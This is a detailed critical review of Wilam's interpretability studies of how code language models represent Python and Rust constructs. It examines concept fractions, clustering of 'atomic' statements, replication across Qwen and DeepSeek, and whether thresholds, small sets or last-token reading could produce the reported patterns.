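Wilam divides the testable items into three groups. The first is six "modular" constructs, each a single statement with no nested body: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. The second is the other 18 keyword constructs, such as `for`, `if`, `return` and function definitions, which need a body, a target or some other structure around them. The third is the 34 builtins.

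At the most lenient threshold ($\varepsilon$ = 0.001, $C$ = 80%), the concept fractions by layer are as follows, in per cent, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Six atomic statements | Other keyword constructs | Builtins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
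| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

In layer 1, nearly every dimension in a universal mask is also in the checker mask, so almost nothing there distinguishes a construct from its keyword. From layer 3 onwards, the fraction of the universal mask that falls outside the checker mask is much larger for atomic statements than for either of the other groups. It peaks at 30.4% in layer 5, so even there about 70% of the dimensions that are consistently active for these statements are also active when the word merely appears in a string, a comment or a name. The fraction doesn't measure how much of the layer handles `import`, or how strongly any dimension responds to it.

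The headline figures come from the strict threshold of 0.5, which keeps only the dimensions with the largest activations. In layer 5, the picture then changes:

| Group | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | Dimensions behind the strict figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six atomic statements | 30.4% | 62.5% | 10 of 16 |
| Other keyword constructs (18) | 9.0% | 58.2% | 32 of 55 |
| Builtins (34) | 3.0% | 0% | 0 of 36 |

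The strict percentages are calculated from very small group totals. The six atomic statements have 16 dimensions between them, fewer than three each out of the 2,048 in the layer. The other constructs have about three each, and the builtins about one. If one of the atomic statements' ten concept-only dimensions had also been active on the checker prompts, their figure would be 9 of 16, or 56.3%, which is below that of the other constructs. The strict threshold therefore gives no real evidence that atomic statements have a larger concept-specific share than other constructs. Only the lenient threshold shows a wide gap between the two groups. The contrast with builtins is much clearer, since 42 of 71 dimensions are concept-only for all keyword constructs together, compared with 0 of 36 for builtins.

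Layer 5 is also unusual. Across the whole model, the mean concept fraction for keyword constructs at the strict threshold is only 9.8%. The 62.5% in the abstract is a maximum ("up to"), about six times that mean.

Wilam attributes the low figures for builtins to their universal masks, which contain only what stays active across many different constructs. The method deliberately removes whatever `print` does in any particular setting, leaving mainly the response to the word. The zero therefore doesn't show that the model represents `print` only as a string of letters.

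From these results Wilam builds a four-tier hierarchy, with the constructs that lack a distinctive keyword at the top, followed by the six atomic statements, the 18 other keyword constructs, and the builtins. The explanation is that the model most needs a separate representation of a construct when no single token identifies it. An assignment or a list comprehension has to be recognised from its structure, while the token `len` is almost enough to identify the builtin. The top tier's position rests on this reasoning alone, because its 19 constructs have no checker prompts and so no concept fraction to compare with the others.

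### The six atomic statements

The concept fraction treats each construct separately. To find out which constructs resemble one another, Wilam compared their concept-only sets. The distance between two sets is one minus their Jaccard similarity, so it is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common.

Ward linkage, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the sets. It starts with each set in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the overall spread within clusters, until only one cluster remains. The merges form a tree, which a researcher cuts at the height that gives the desired number of clusters. Wilam cut it to get four clusters.

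In layer 3, the six atomic statements formed a single cluster. Wilam calls it the "atomicity super-cluster" and considers it the clearest evidence that the model organises constructs by computational structure instead of meaning. A `break` leaves a loop and an `import` loads a module, so similar meaning can't easily explain why they would activate the same dimensions. On this account, their shared feature is that each is complete in one statement.

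In later layers, including layer 5, the same cut splits the six statements across at least two branches of the tree. According to Wilam, they remain closer to each other than to other items, but they no longer form one of the four clusters. The single cluster therefore appears two layers before the concept fraction of these statements peaks.

A second measure only partly supports the group. Wilam counted the layers in which each item was significantly more similar to its nearest neighbours than expected by chance. `break` came first with three layers out of eight, followed by `from … import` and `assert`. The other three members, `continue`, `import` and `pass`, tied with a broader set of items, so this measure does not set them apart.

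The paper is also not entirely clear about which sets the algorithm clustered. It refers to the concept-only sets of all 106 items, but 48 of those items have no checker prompts and hence nothing to subtract, so their whole universal masks were presumably used instead. If so, the tree combines sets reduced by subtraction with larger, unsubtracted ones, which could affect how the items are grouped.

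The shared property is loosely defined too. A `return` statement also fits on one line and has no nested body, yet it belongs to the group of 18. A `break` depends on a surrounding loop, and an `import` has to name a module. Someone else might reasonably define "atomic" differently. Wilam treats the grouping as a prediction about other models and languages, so it is at least possible to check whether the same six recur.

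### Stability across nine settings

The thresholds are the obvious possible source of an artefact, since a permissive one would put something on every list. Wilam repeated the whole extraction with three values of $\varepsilon$ and three of $C$, rebuilding the universal and checker masks each time. The table gives the mean concept fraction (%) for keyword constructs and then for builtins. These figures appear to average over all eight layers.

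| | $C$ = 20% | $C$ = 50% | $C$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 8.3 / 2.4 |
| $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 8.5 / 1.5 | 8.5 / 1.5 | 8.5 / 1.6 |
| $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | 9.9 / 0.5 | 9.9 / 0.5 | 9.8 / 0.3 |

All 106 items have a non-empty universal mask in all nine settings, including the strictest, and keyword constructs have a higher concept fraction than builtins in every setting. Wilam reasons that if the lists were by-products of a lenient threshold, raising it should empty some of them and change the order of the constructs.

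The first part relies on a comparison with random masks. Suppose each context activated a random quarter of the 2,048 dimensions, independently of the other contexts. The expected number of dimensions active in all of $m$ contexts would be

$$2048 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^m.$$

With six contexts this falls to 0.5, and with the 30 or so that an average construct has, it is practically zero. The real masks clearly don't behave like that. But the real prompts are all short Python programs, and a dimension that is active on all Python code would survive every intersection. Survival alone therefore means little. In layer 5 at the strict threshold, all 36 dimensions that survived for the builtins were also active on the checker prompts. The claim that circuitry is dedicated to a construct therefore depends on the subtraction, and whether the procedure can create such a result is a separate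 question.

For the second part, these data clearly show a gap between constructs and builtins. The gap is at least 2.8-fold in the top row of the table and ranges from about fivefold to more than thirtyfold in the two lower rows. (The appendix gives a range of four to nine times for all nine settings, which doesn't match the table.) However, the nine settings provide fewer than nine independent checks, because changing $C$ has almost no effect once $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or more. The six settings in the lower rows therefore amount to about two.

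Wilam also states that the ranking of individual constructs stays the same across the grid, but reports only these group averages and no rank correlation. The averages can't show whether, for example, `assert` stays ahead of `while`. The size of the effect can also vary widely even when the order of the groups is stable. In the top row, it changes fivefold, from 1.6% to 8.3%, when only the consistency filter changes.

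### The limits Wilam states

Most of the limits Wilam lists concern scope. The study covers one small, unusual model and one programming language. It measures only what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, not attention or the hidden neurons inside those blocks. Reading only the last token could miss a representation spread over several positions. The five categories of checker prompt also omit some places where a keyword can appear without its construct, such as docstrings, type annotations and f-strings (strings with code embedded in them). A dimension that responds to the word `import` in a docstring but not in an ordinary string or comment would wrongly count as concept-only.

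The most important limit is that Wilam ablated nothing in the original study. The concept-only dimensions for `import` are active when the model processes an import statement, but the model might predict the next token just as well without them. Wilam acknowledges that some may be "epiphenomenal", accompanying the processing of a construct without contributing to it. The follow-up study of July 2026 does include ablations on Python prompts, but in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a dense model, rather than in the sparse model from which the original sets came.

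## Do the clusters recur in other models and in Rust?

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam predicted that groupings like the six atomic statements would appear in other models and languages. Two months later, Wilam tested this in *What, Where, and How* (July 2026), using two ordinary dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, each on both Python and Rust. Rust is a compiled language with much stricter rules than Python about types and memory.

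The Python list has the same 58 testable items as before. The Rust list has 57, made up of six atomic statements, 15 other constructs and 36 "objects", the counterpart of Python's builtins. Wilam left out Rust's ownership operators, such as `&`, because their symbols can't be separated from what they do.

The prompts, the checker prompts and the reading position (the last token) follow the earlier design, but the thresholds behave differently in a dense model, where few outputs are exactly zero. At a threshold of 0.001, nearly every output dimension counts as active. At 0.1, the concept fractions are close to zero. Constructs begin to differ only at 0.5, so Wilam used 0.5 throughout. The consistency filter has no effect, because every dimension that passes the threshold does so on all variations of a prompt. All the results below therefore depend on a single usable setting, whereas the earlier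 study had nine to compare.

### Agreement on which constructs, disagreement on depth

For each language, Wilam ranked the items by concept fraction in each of the two models. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the language and the prediction task determine which constructs get dedicated circuitry, regardless of the model.

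The Python correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If both models ranked all 24 keyword constructs above all 34 builtins, and the order within each group was random, the expected correlation would be 0.73, which is higher than the one observed. The groups actually overlap in the rankings, so the models may also agree within them, but Wilam doesn't report a separate correlation for each group. The small p-values (below 10⁻⁷) only rule out completely unrelated rankings. In Rust, the groups have similar average fractions, so group membership probably explains less of the agreement, which makes the Rust correlation better evidence that the models agree about individual constructs.

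The concept fraction peaks much later in Qwen than in DeepSeek. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it peaks around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it peaks at layers 6 to 7 for both languages. Wilam describes a gap of 12 to 13 layers in both languages, but the Rust figures give 10 to 11. As a share of total depth, the peaks are at roughly 60–70% in Qwen and 20% in DeepSeek.

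DeepSeek's early peak may also rest on very few dimensions. For the six atomic Python statements, its masks are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. Their concept fraction at layer 6 or 7 is therefore a ratio of two very small numbers, and one or two dimensions could change it a lot. The peak marks the layer where the largest share of a mask is concept-only, which may not be where the model does most of its processing of a construct.

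### What "replicates" means for the six statements

Wilam reports that the atomic group replicates in both dense models. Most of the evidence concerns how the size of a construct's mask changes from layer to layer. Wilam sorts these growth curves into classes. In Qwen, the "two-phase" class has a sharp spike in layers 2 to 3 and a later rise, and it contains exactly the six Python statements that the earlier study singled out.

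In DeepSeek, the same six constructs fall into a different class, "build-and-hold", with no early spike and a smooth climb after layers 10 to 12. In the sparse model, their curve had a third shape, rising and then falling. The growth pattern therefore doesn't replicate. The finding that the six share a pattern other constructs lack might replicate, depending on what else is in DeepSeek's class. If the class contained only these six of the 58 items, the odds of a random class of six matching them would be about one in 40 million. If it contained 40 items, all six would land in it by chance about one time in ten.

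Wilam doesn't name any other members of the class or say that there are none. The summary of the code release, *Atlas2x2* by piotrwilam, also gives the six-member class only for Qwen. The class may be larger in DeepSeek, because Wilam elsewhere describes build-and-hold as that model's general profile.

Wilam also reports that the two models put 88.6% of Python items and 85.1% of Rust items in the same growth class. These percentages can't come from 58 and 57 items. For example, 51 of 58 is 87.9% and 52 of 58 is 89.7%, so the comparison must cover a different set of items. The comparison also lacks a chance baseline. If each model placed 90% of items in the same large class, the two would agree on 82% of items by chance alone.

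Clustering the concept-only sets, as in the original study, gives more direct evidence. In layer 14 of both models, the six statements form a recognisable group in the tree. This supports the claim that the statements share output dimensions in more than one model, although Wilam gives no overlap figure or significance test for either group.

The concept fractions, on the other hand, do not replicate in DeepSeek. The table gives the average for each group.

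| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic statements | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other constructs | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Builtins or objects | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

Atomic Python statements have more than three times the concept fraction of other constructs in Qwen, but a slightly lower fraction than other constructs in DeepSeek. The second tier of the earlier hierarchy, which places atomic statements above other keyword constructs, therefore appears in only one of the two dense models. Python builtins come last in both.

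Rust is a harder test of the idea that the keywords share the property of being complete in one statement. Qwen's two-phase class for Rust contains only `use` and `super`. `use` is Rust's version of `import`, but `super` refers to the parent module inside a longer path, so it isn't a statement. Rust's `break` and `continue` are about as self-contained as Python's and are on Wilam's Rust list, yet neither is in the class. Wilam notes that `use` and `super` both belong to the module system, which is a different explanation from atomicity.

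### Does Rust get more circuitry?

Averaged over all items, the concept fraction is higher in Rust than in Python, by a factor of 2.91 in Qwen and 2.07 in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes it easier to tell a construct from its bare keyword. The factor is largest for constructs with low fractions in Python, at 7.2 for `return`, 5.1 for `for` and 4.4 for `if`. The fraction is lower for Rust's `use` than for Python's `import`.

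Much of the overall difference comes from the last row of the table. Python's 34 builtins score close to zero and pull its average down, while Rust's 36 objects score about as high as its syntax. Without that row, Rust's advantage shrinks to about 1.7 times in Qwen and 1.5 times in DeepSeek. The objects and builtins are also used differently, since a Rust type or trait name often appears in a declaration, whereas a Python builtin such as `len` usually appears in a call. The prompts for the two groups are therefore likely to differ in ways that have little to do with how strict the language is.

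Rust's keywords aren't clearly less ambiguous either. Its `for` opens loops but also appears in `impl Display for Point`, which declares that the type `Point` has certain methods.

The amount of training data can't explain the difference, at least in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists 120.68 GB of Python in the model's training data and 0.61 GB of Rust, so there is almost 200 times as much Python. If the concept fraction measures what the model has learned about a construct, it is surprising that Rust scores twice as high with so few examples. Wilam's explanation allows for this, since a model may need few examples to learn a distinctive syntax. The fraction could also mostly reflect how much the Rust prompts differ from their checker prompts, which would explain the higher score too.

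### Nine type and trait names

The most striking result from Rust is a group of nine names in layer 14 of Qwen. Clustering the concept-only sets suggested four groups, and Wilam compared the average Jaccard similarity within each group with that of 10,000 random groups of the same size.

| Group | Members | Jaccard similarity | Random groups | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type system | `Enum`, `Send`, `Option`, `Iterator`, `Copy`, `Eq`, `Drop`, `Debug`, `ToString` | 0.535 | 0.112 | < 0.001 |
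| Data definition | `Struct`, `Let`, `String`, `Trait`, `Default`, `Display`, `Hash`, `Return`, `Read` | 0.199 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Memory and ownership | `Pin`, `Mutex`, `Arc`, `Box`, `Vec`, `Impl`, `Async`, `Move`, `Future` | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| Control flow and modules | `Fn`, `Pub`, `Use`, `Crate`, `While`, `Break`, `Loop`, `If`, `Match` | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.292 |

Seven of the nine names in the first group are traits, which are sets of methods or guarantees that a type can have. For example, `Debug` lets a program print a value for inspection, and `Copy` marks values that can be duplicated by copying their bits. The other two are `Option`, a type for values that may be missing, and `enum`, the keyword used to define types like `Option`. Wilam argues that the model has grouped the nine by their role in the type system, which isn't visible in the surface syntax.

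The overlap is large, but the label doesn't explain the group's membership, because `Default`, `Display`, `Hash`, `Read` and `Future` are also traits and all five are in other groups. `Display` and `Debug` are in different groups even though both turn a value into text. Whatever the nine share must be narrower than being a trait, and it could be a property of the prompts written for them. Random groups are an easy comparison here, and even against them the evidence for the two middle groups is weak, since neither p-value would remain significant after correcting for testing four groups.

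Wilam concludes from the last row that Qwen has no detectable specialised machinery for Rust's control flow. But four of the group's nine members (`fn`, `pub`, `use` and `crate`) define functions, set visibility or deal with modules, so only ten of the 36 pairs compare one control-flow construct with another. This mixed group is no tighter than chance, but `while`, `loop`, `break`, `if` and `match` might still form a group of their own. Control-flow keywords do cluster in Python at the same layer.

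Wilam reported the type-and-trait cluster at only one layer of Qwen and did not detect it in DeepSeek. However, the reported comparison is again at layer 14, and the study's results suggest that this layer is not equivalent in the two models. It comes shortly before Qwen's peak for Rust and well after DeepSeek's. Searching all of DeepSeek's layers would be a fairer test.

### Neurons shared between Python and Rust

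To see whether a model uses the same output dimensions in both languages, Wilam matched seven kinds of construct. For each kind, Wilam combined the concept-only sets of the relevant constructs within each language, then divided the number of dimensions common to both languages by the size of the smaller combined set. The table gives the average over layers.

| Kind of construct | Same keyword in both languages? | Qwen | DeepSeek |
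|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | Yes | 0.340 | 0.525 |
| Loop control | Yes | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Branching | Yes | 0.271 | 0.517 |
| Return | Yes | 0.177 | 0.503 |
| Type definition | No | 0.146 | 0.434 |
| Module import | No | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| Function definition | No | 0.038 | 0.149 |

Wilam counts a pair as shared if the figure exceeds 10%. All seven pairs pass in DeepSeek and six pass in Qwen, where the exception is the pair `def` and `fn`. Wilam says the cutoff hardly matters, but at 15% the counts would fall to six in DeepSeek and four in Qwen. The average figure is nearly twice as high in DeepSeek (0.387) as in Qwen (0.199). The pairs fall in a similar order in both models (rank correlation 0.79), though there are only seven of them.

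The second column suggests that part of this order simply reflects whether the two languages use the same words. In Qwen, the four kinds that use the same words in both languages all score higher than the three that don't. The same is true in DeepSeek, except that type definition scores above loop control. Subtracting the checker mask is meant to remove the response to the word itself, but these scores are what we would expect if some of it remained.

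The sharing figures also need to be compared with chance. For two random sets, the expected share of the smaller one that falls in the larger is the larger one's size divided by the number of dimensions. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, give 3,584 output dimensions per layer for the 7B model. In layer 19, the concept-only set for Python's `break` has 362 members, so on average 10.1% of a smaller random set would fall in it, just above the cutoff. The larger figures probably exceed chance, but the comparison between models is uncertain because DeepSeek may simply have larger sets. Overlaps between unrelated constructs, such as Python's `for` and Rust's `use`, would be a suitable baseline.

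The ablations of whole-language neurons also suggested that the sharing of neurons between languages varies by model. Kargaran and colleagues think CodeLlama's code-heavy training made its neurons more widely shared than Llama 3.1's. But sharing may not be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues found that removing Llama's JavaScript neurons improved its Python, which wouldn't be expected if the two languages simply shared neurons.

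### What agreement between two models can show

If Qwen and DeepSeek both rank a construct highly, the result is not specific to one model. That doesn't mean the same neurons recur, and even within one model, the neurons in a cluster can change. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B through training and recorded the 5% of hidden neurons that responded most to each construct. Only 14% of the neurons in the group after 84 billion tokens were still in it after 2 trillion.

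The agreement might also come from the method, because Wilam used the same prompt design, threshold and subtraction in both models. A concept fraction depends on the difference between two sets of prompts. An `import` prompt may end with the name of a module, while its checker prompts end with a string or a number. A `for` prompt may end with an assignment in the loop's body, which looks more like its checker prompts. Almost any network would then show a larger difference for `import` than for `for`, and two networks would produce similar rankings without having learned anything about loops or imports. The prompts can't explain everything, because they gave atomic statements a clear advantage in Qwen and none in DeepSeek, but they could still account for some of the correlation.

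Experiments with untrained networks suggest the concern is realistic. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks shared structure well above chance when shown the same images, although this structure differed strongly from what trained networks shared. For code, Wilam found in the calibrated study that an untrained OpenCoder gave similar profiles for two separately drawn sets of prompts. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.71, compared with 0.98 or more after training. This compares one network with itself, but it shows that prompts and architecture alone can produce a repeatable pattern.

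Shuffling the names of constructs wouldn't provide an adequate null here, because it would destroy any pattern that comes from the prompts. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, explains that shuffling a concept across positions similarly destroys its smoothness, so every smooth concept easily beats the shuffled version. *PhysSAE* instead runs untrained networks through the same procedure and requires the trained network to score above their 95th percentile. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise shows that common measures of similarity between models can be well above zero for unrelated representations, by an amount that depends on the models' width and the number of samples.

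Even if the agreement is learned, the two models are not very independent. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on public GitHub repositories created before February 2023. Hui and colleagues used those created before February 2024 and filtered them similarly, so the two training sets probably overlap heavily. Both teams also trained their models to predict the next token and fill in missing passages. This sort of training on GitHub code may produce the common ranking, and a model trained on different material might rank constructs differently.

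The differences between the models are even harder to interpret. Wilam sees two processing styles. Qwen is late and sharp, with tight clusters and less sharing, while DeepSeek is early and smooth, with looser clusters and more sharing. But any list of differences between two models will divide into two profiles, and Wilam accepts that a third model is needed to test whether these traits occur together. So far, the calibrated method has been applied only to OpenCoder.

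An untrained control would take less computing than adding a third model. Wilam's extraction for all four combinations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Running the same prompts through randomly initialised copies of Qwen and DeepSeek, with the threshold adjusted to keep a similar number of dimensions, would show how much of the 0.638 and 0.673 correlations appears without training.

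## Could the extraction procedure create these clusters?

Running the extraction procedure on untrained copies of Qwen and DeepSeek would show whether it can produce clusters by itself, but not which step is responsible. Wilam published enough counts to examine several steps separately with simple arithmetic. The calculations below are new unless credited to a study. They rely on published totals, so examining the released prompts and masks could still overturn them.

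### Intersections that stay non-empty

All 106 universal masks have members, which Wilam treats as evidence that the model encodes constructs as units. A dimension that is active at random would almost never survive so many contexts, but one that is active on all Python code always would. The table shows how quickly the chance of surviving rises between these extremes.

| Share of contexts in which a dimension is active | Chance of surviving 20 contexts (average builtin) | Chance of surviving 30 contexts (average construct) |
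|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 90% | 12% | 4% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The published counts could come mostly from a single dimension that is always active. In layer 5 at the strict threshold, the counts of shared dimensions (those in both the universal mask and the checker mask) are 6 for the six atomic statements, 23 for the 18 other constructs and 36 for the 34 builtins. A dimension that was active on every prompt would be counted once per item, contributing 6, 18 and 34, or all but 7 of the 65. These counts don't prove that there is such a dimension, because they would be the same if each builtin had its own dimension that responded to its name.

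A sparse model could easily have such a dimension. The models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* have bias terms, which are constants that a block adds to its output regardless of the input. Training forces most of them to zero, but a bias of 0.8 on one output dimension would keep that dimension above the 0.5 threshold on every prompt unless the hidden neurons cancelled the bias.

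Ordinary language models have something similar. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) looked for last-layer dimensions whose typical activation, across 50,000 passages of text, was among the most extreme 1%. It found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models. Setting these dimensions to zero cut the accuracy of Pythia-12B's next-token predictions from 43.0% to 34.3%, and in most of the models the dimensions helped to predict very common words. So a dimension can be active on nearly everything and still affect the model's predictions, without being specific to any particular construct.

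*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes *massive activations*, a related phenomenon, as a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual and hardly change from one input to another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that their direction in Qwen3-4B stayed much the same across tasks. Pressure towards sparsity doesn't necessarily remove them, and in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) it made them stronger. They are probably less important here because they occur at a single position, often the first token, and Wilam reads the last.

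Random activity can also pass the consistency filter at the most lenient of the nine settings, which combines the lowest threshold with the loosest filter. Suppose a random quarter of the dimensions is active on each separate prompt. With the filter at 20%, a dimension enters the mask for a pair if it is active on at least 10 of the 50 prompts, which happens 84% of the time. The chance that it does so in all 30 contexts is about 0.5%, so about ten of the 2,048 dimensions would remain. With the filter at 50% or 80%, practically none would. A non-empty mask at the most lenient setting is therefore no evidence of structure.

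The best argument in Wilam's favour is that none of this can explain the concept-only sets. A dimension that is always active is active on the checker prompts too, so the subtraction removes it. A dimension that is *nearly* always active might pass every context and then happen to fail the checker test, but this should be rare. If it passes each test with probability $p$, it fails the extra one with probability $1-p$. At the strict threshold in layer 5, 42 of the 71 dimensions in the keyword constructs' masks (59%) are concept-only. For chance failures to produce that share, $p$ would have to be about 0.41, and a dimension with that probability would pass all 30 contexts about twice in a trillion attempts. Something systematic must therefore differ between the construct prompts and the checker prompts, which may or may not be the construct itself.

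Wilam released the masks with the indices of their members, so one can test the one-dimension explanation without running the model, by counting how many of the 106 universal masks in layer 5 contain each dimension. If one index appears in nearly all of them, the fact that every construct has a non-empty mask is very weak evidence about constructs. A more general check is to draw 30 masks at random from pairs with different constructs and intersect them. Any dimension that remains responds to Python code in general, or at least to the prompts in general, so a construct's mask should count as evidence only to the extent that it contains other dimensions.

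### Sets of one or two dimensions

If one always-active dimension does account for most of the shared counts, removing it changes the percentages a good deal:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Shared without one always-active dimension | Published concept fraction | Adjusted concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six atomic statements | 10 | 6 | 0 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Other keyword constructs (18) | 32 | 23 | 5 | 58.2% | 86.5% |
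| Builtins (34) | 0 | 36 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The adjusted figures are no more trustworthy than the published ones. Removing a single dimension from the count can raise a percentage from 62.5 to 100. The comparison with builtins also becomes weaker, because it now uses two dimensions instead of 36.

There may be even fewer distinct dimensions than the table suggests, because the totals count a dimension once for every construct that has it. The six atomic statements have ten concept-only entries between them, which could come from as few as two dimensions if the statements overlap as heavily as Wilam's clustering implies. Evidence that the statements share dimensions therefore also suggests that their percentage rests on less independent evidence.

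Jaccard similarity is just as unstable for small sets. Suppose `break` has the concept-only set {3, 8} and `import` has {3, 15}. Their similarity is 1/3. If a tiny change in activation puts dimension 15 below the threshold, the similarity rises to 1/2. If another tiny change removes dimension 8, it rises to 1, and the clustering algorithm treats the two constructs as identical.

Small sets also overlap by chance more often than a naive calculation suggests, because they may draw on only a few of the available dimensions. If only ten dimensions ever appeared in a layer's concept-only sets, and each construct were given two of them at random, any two constructs would share at least one dimension 38% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the sets drew on all 2,048 dimensions. A null model for the overlap therefore has to sample only from the dimensions that appear in these sets.

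Empty sets could also create a cluster. At the strict threshold in layer 5, all 34 testable builtins have an empty concept-only set, and the Jaccard similarity of two empty sets is 0 divided by 0, so the software has to assign a value. If it counts them as identical, the tree will contain a large, perfectly tight cluster of items that share only a lack of data. Wilam left empty sets out of the tree in the Rust study. For the earlier Python tree, Wilam states neither how the software treated them nor which threshold the sets came from.

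Small sets can't fully explain the gap between constructs and builtins, because the gap also appears at the lenient threshold, where masks contain more dimensions. The sets are also not always tiny in the dense models. In layers 18 to 21 of Qwen, Wilam gives concept-only sets of 44 dimensions for `for`, 72 for `import`, 176 for `assert` and 473 for `try`. Losing one dimension barely changes a set of that size. Small set size mostly affects the sparse model's figures at the strict threshold and the layers where DeepSeek's masks are nearly empty.

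One could measure the instability by repeatedly drawing a random sample of each construct's contexts, rebuilding the masks and the tree, and recording how often the same six statements cluster together. Reporting the number of distinct dimensions next to every percentage would also help.

### A fixed threshold

In the dense models, differences between constructs appeared only at 0.5, the highest of the three thresholds Wilam tried. The results therefore don't show whether the differences persist at 1 or 2, or occur only near 0.5.

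The threshold affects which differences in response count, as well as how many dimensions count as active. A dimension that averages 0.51 on import statements and 0.49 on the checker prompts may be classed as concept-only, although it responds almost equally to both. One that averages 6 on import statements and 0.6 on the checker prompts is classed as shared, although it responds ten times as strongly to the import statements.

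A fixed threshold also means different things in different places, since the size of activations varies widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. These are not the models in Wilam's study, and a maximum says little about a typical dimension, but differences in typical size would have a large effect. Suppose the 3,584 outputs of a layer in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B follow a normal distribution around zero. The number above 0.5 in absolute value then depends only on their spread:

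| Standard deviation of the outputs | Share above 0.5 | Dimensions in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 163 |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 1,137 |
| 1 | 61.7% | 2,212 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 3,298 |

If the outputs grow from layer to layer, the mask will grow too, even if the model does nothing more with the construct. This could affect the growth curves that set the six atomic statements apart, because they measure mask size. Wilam accepts that the masks in Qwen's late layers contain nearly every dimension, and regards this as saturation rather than a meaningful peak. The study therefore relies on a measure that compares early layers with late ones. For the six statements, this measure ranges from 0.73 to 0.90 in Qwen and from 0.05 to 0.11 in DeepSeek.

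All constructs pass through the same layers, so the growth of outputs with depth can't by itself explain why the six statements have an early spike in Qwen and other constructs don't. The outputs would also have to differ in size between prompts, which might happen because of the construct or because the prompts end in different kinds of token.

It is also odd that the consistency filter has no effect. Wilam takes this as a sign that the dimensions are stable detectors, but the activations are continuous, and the variations change names, nesting and surrounding code. A dimension that averages 0.5 should be above the threshold on some variations and below it on others, and at least a few of the thousands of dimensions should behave like this. One possible explanation is that the code averages the activations before applying the threshold, which would force every dimension to pass on all variations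 or none. The contents list of piotrwilam's code release mentions masks at the three thresholds but no raw activations for the dense models, so checking the filter would probably require rerunning the models.

There are two good replies. In the sparse model, constructs had a higher concept fraction than builtins at all three thresholds, and many of that model's outputs are exactly zero, which makes a threshold less arbitrary. For Qwen, Wilam also trained linear probes, which need no threshold, to tell construct prompts from checker prompts for each of the 24 Python constructs with a keyword. Accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% in every layer. Constructs with similar probes tended to have overlapping concept-only sets, and this correlation peaked at 0.645 in layer 20. The threshold therefore doesn't create the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

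But the probes don't show what that difference is. Their accuracy is already near its maximum in the first layer, after only one attention block has combined information from different tokens. This suggests that something simple, such as how the prompts end, is enough to tell them apart.

A convincing test of the threshold would plot the concept fraction for each layer over a continuous range of thresholds, perhaps from 0.05 to 5. It would also express each threshold relative to the usual spread of its dimension, much as Wilam's later calibrated study does for its responses. If the ranking of constructs stays the same over most of that range, the choice of 0.5 doesn't matter much.

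### Reading at the last token

Both studies record activations at the last token of the prompt, but the distance between that token and the keyword varies. The last token is the keyword itself in a `break` statement, one word after it in `import math`, and at the end of the body in a `for` loop.

Suppose a construct raises a dimension to 2.0 at its keyword, and the response halves with each later token. After `import math`, the response is still 1.0, above the strict threshold. Ten tokens after `for`, it is 0.002. The loop would appear to have less dedicated circuitry than the import, although the model responded equally to both keywords. The six atomic statements might then have high concept fractions and resemble one another because they are short. Wilam describes them as single statements with no nested body, and such prompts are likely to end near the keyword.

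The checker prompts may not correct for this, because most of them end in a different token. Wilam's five examples for `break` end in a closing quotation mark, the word `break` in a comment, a number, a closing brace and a closing parenthesis. A dimension that is active whenever `break` is the last token, whatever its role, is active on every prompt that ends in a `break` statement, but on only the comments among the checker prompts. If the five kinds are equally common, that is 10 of the 50 checker prompts, or 20%. With the consistency filter at 80%, the dimension stays out of the checker mask, so the procedure counts a pure token detector as concept-only. Lowering the filter to 20% puts the dimension in the checker mask, and the subtraction then removes it.

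The published results partly fit this account. At the lowest threshold, the mean concept fraction for keyword constructs falls from 8.3% to 1.6% as the filter loosens from 80% to 20%. But a looser filter would probably lower the fraction even if the account were wrong, because it lets more dimensions of every kind into the checker mask. At the two higher thresholds, the fraction hardly changes, which is evidence against the account if comments make up at least a fifth of the checker prompts.

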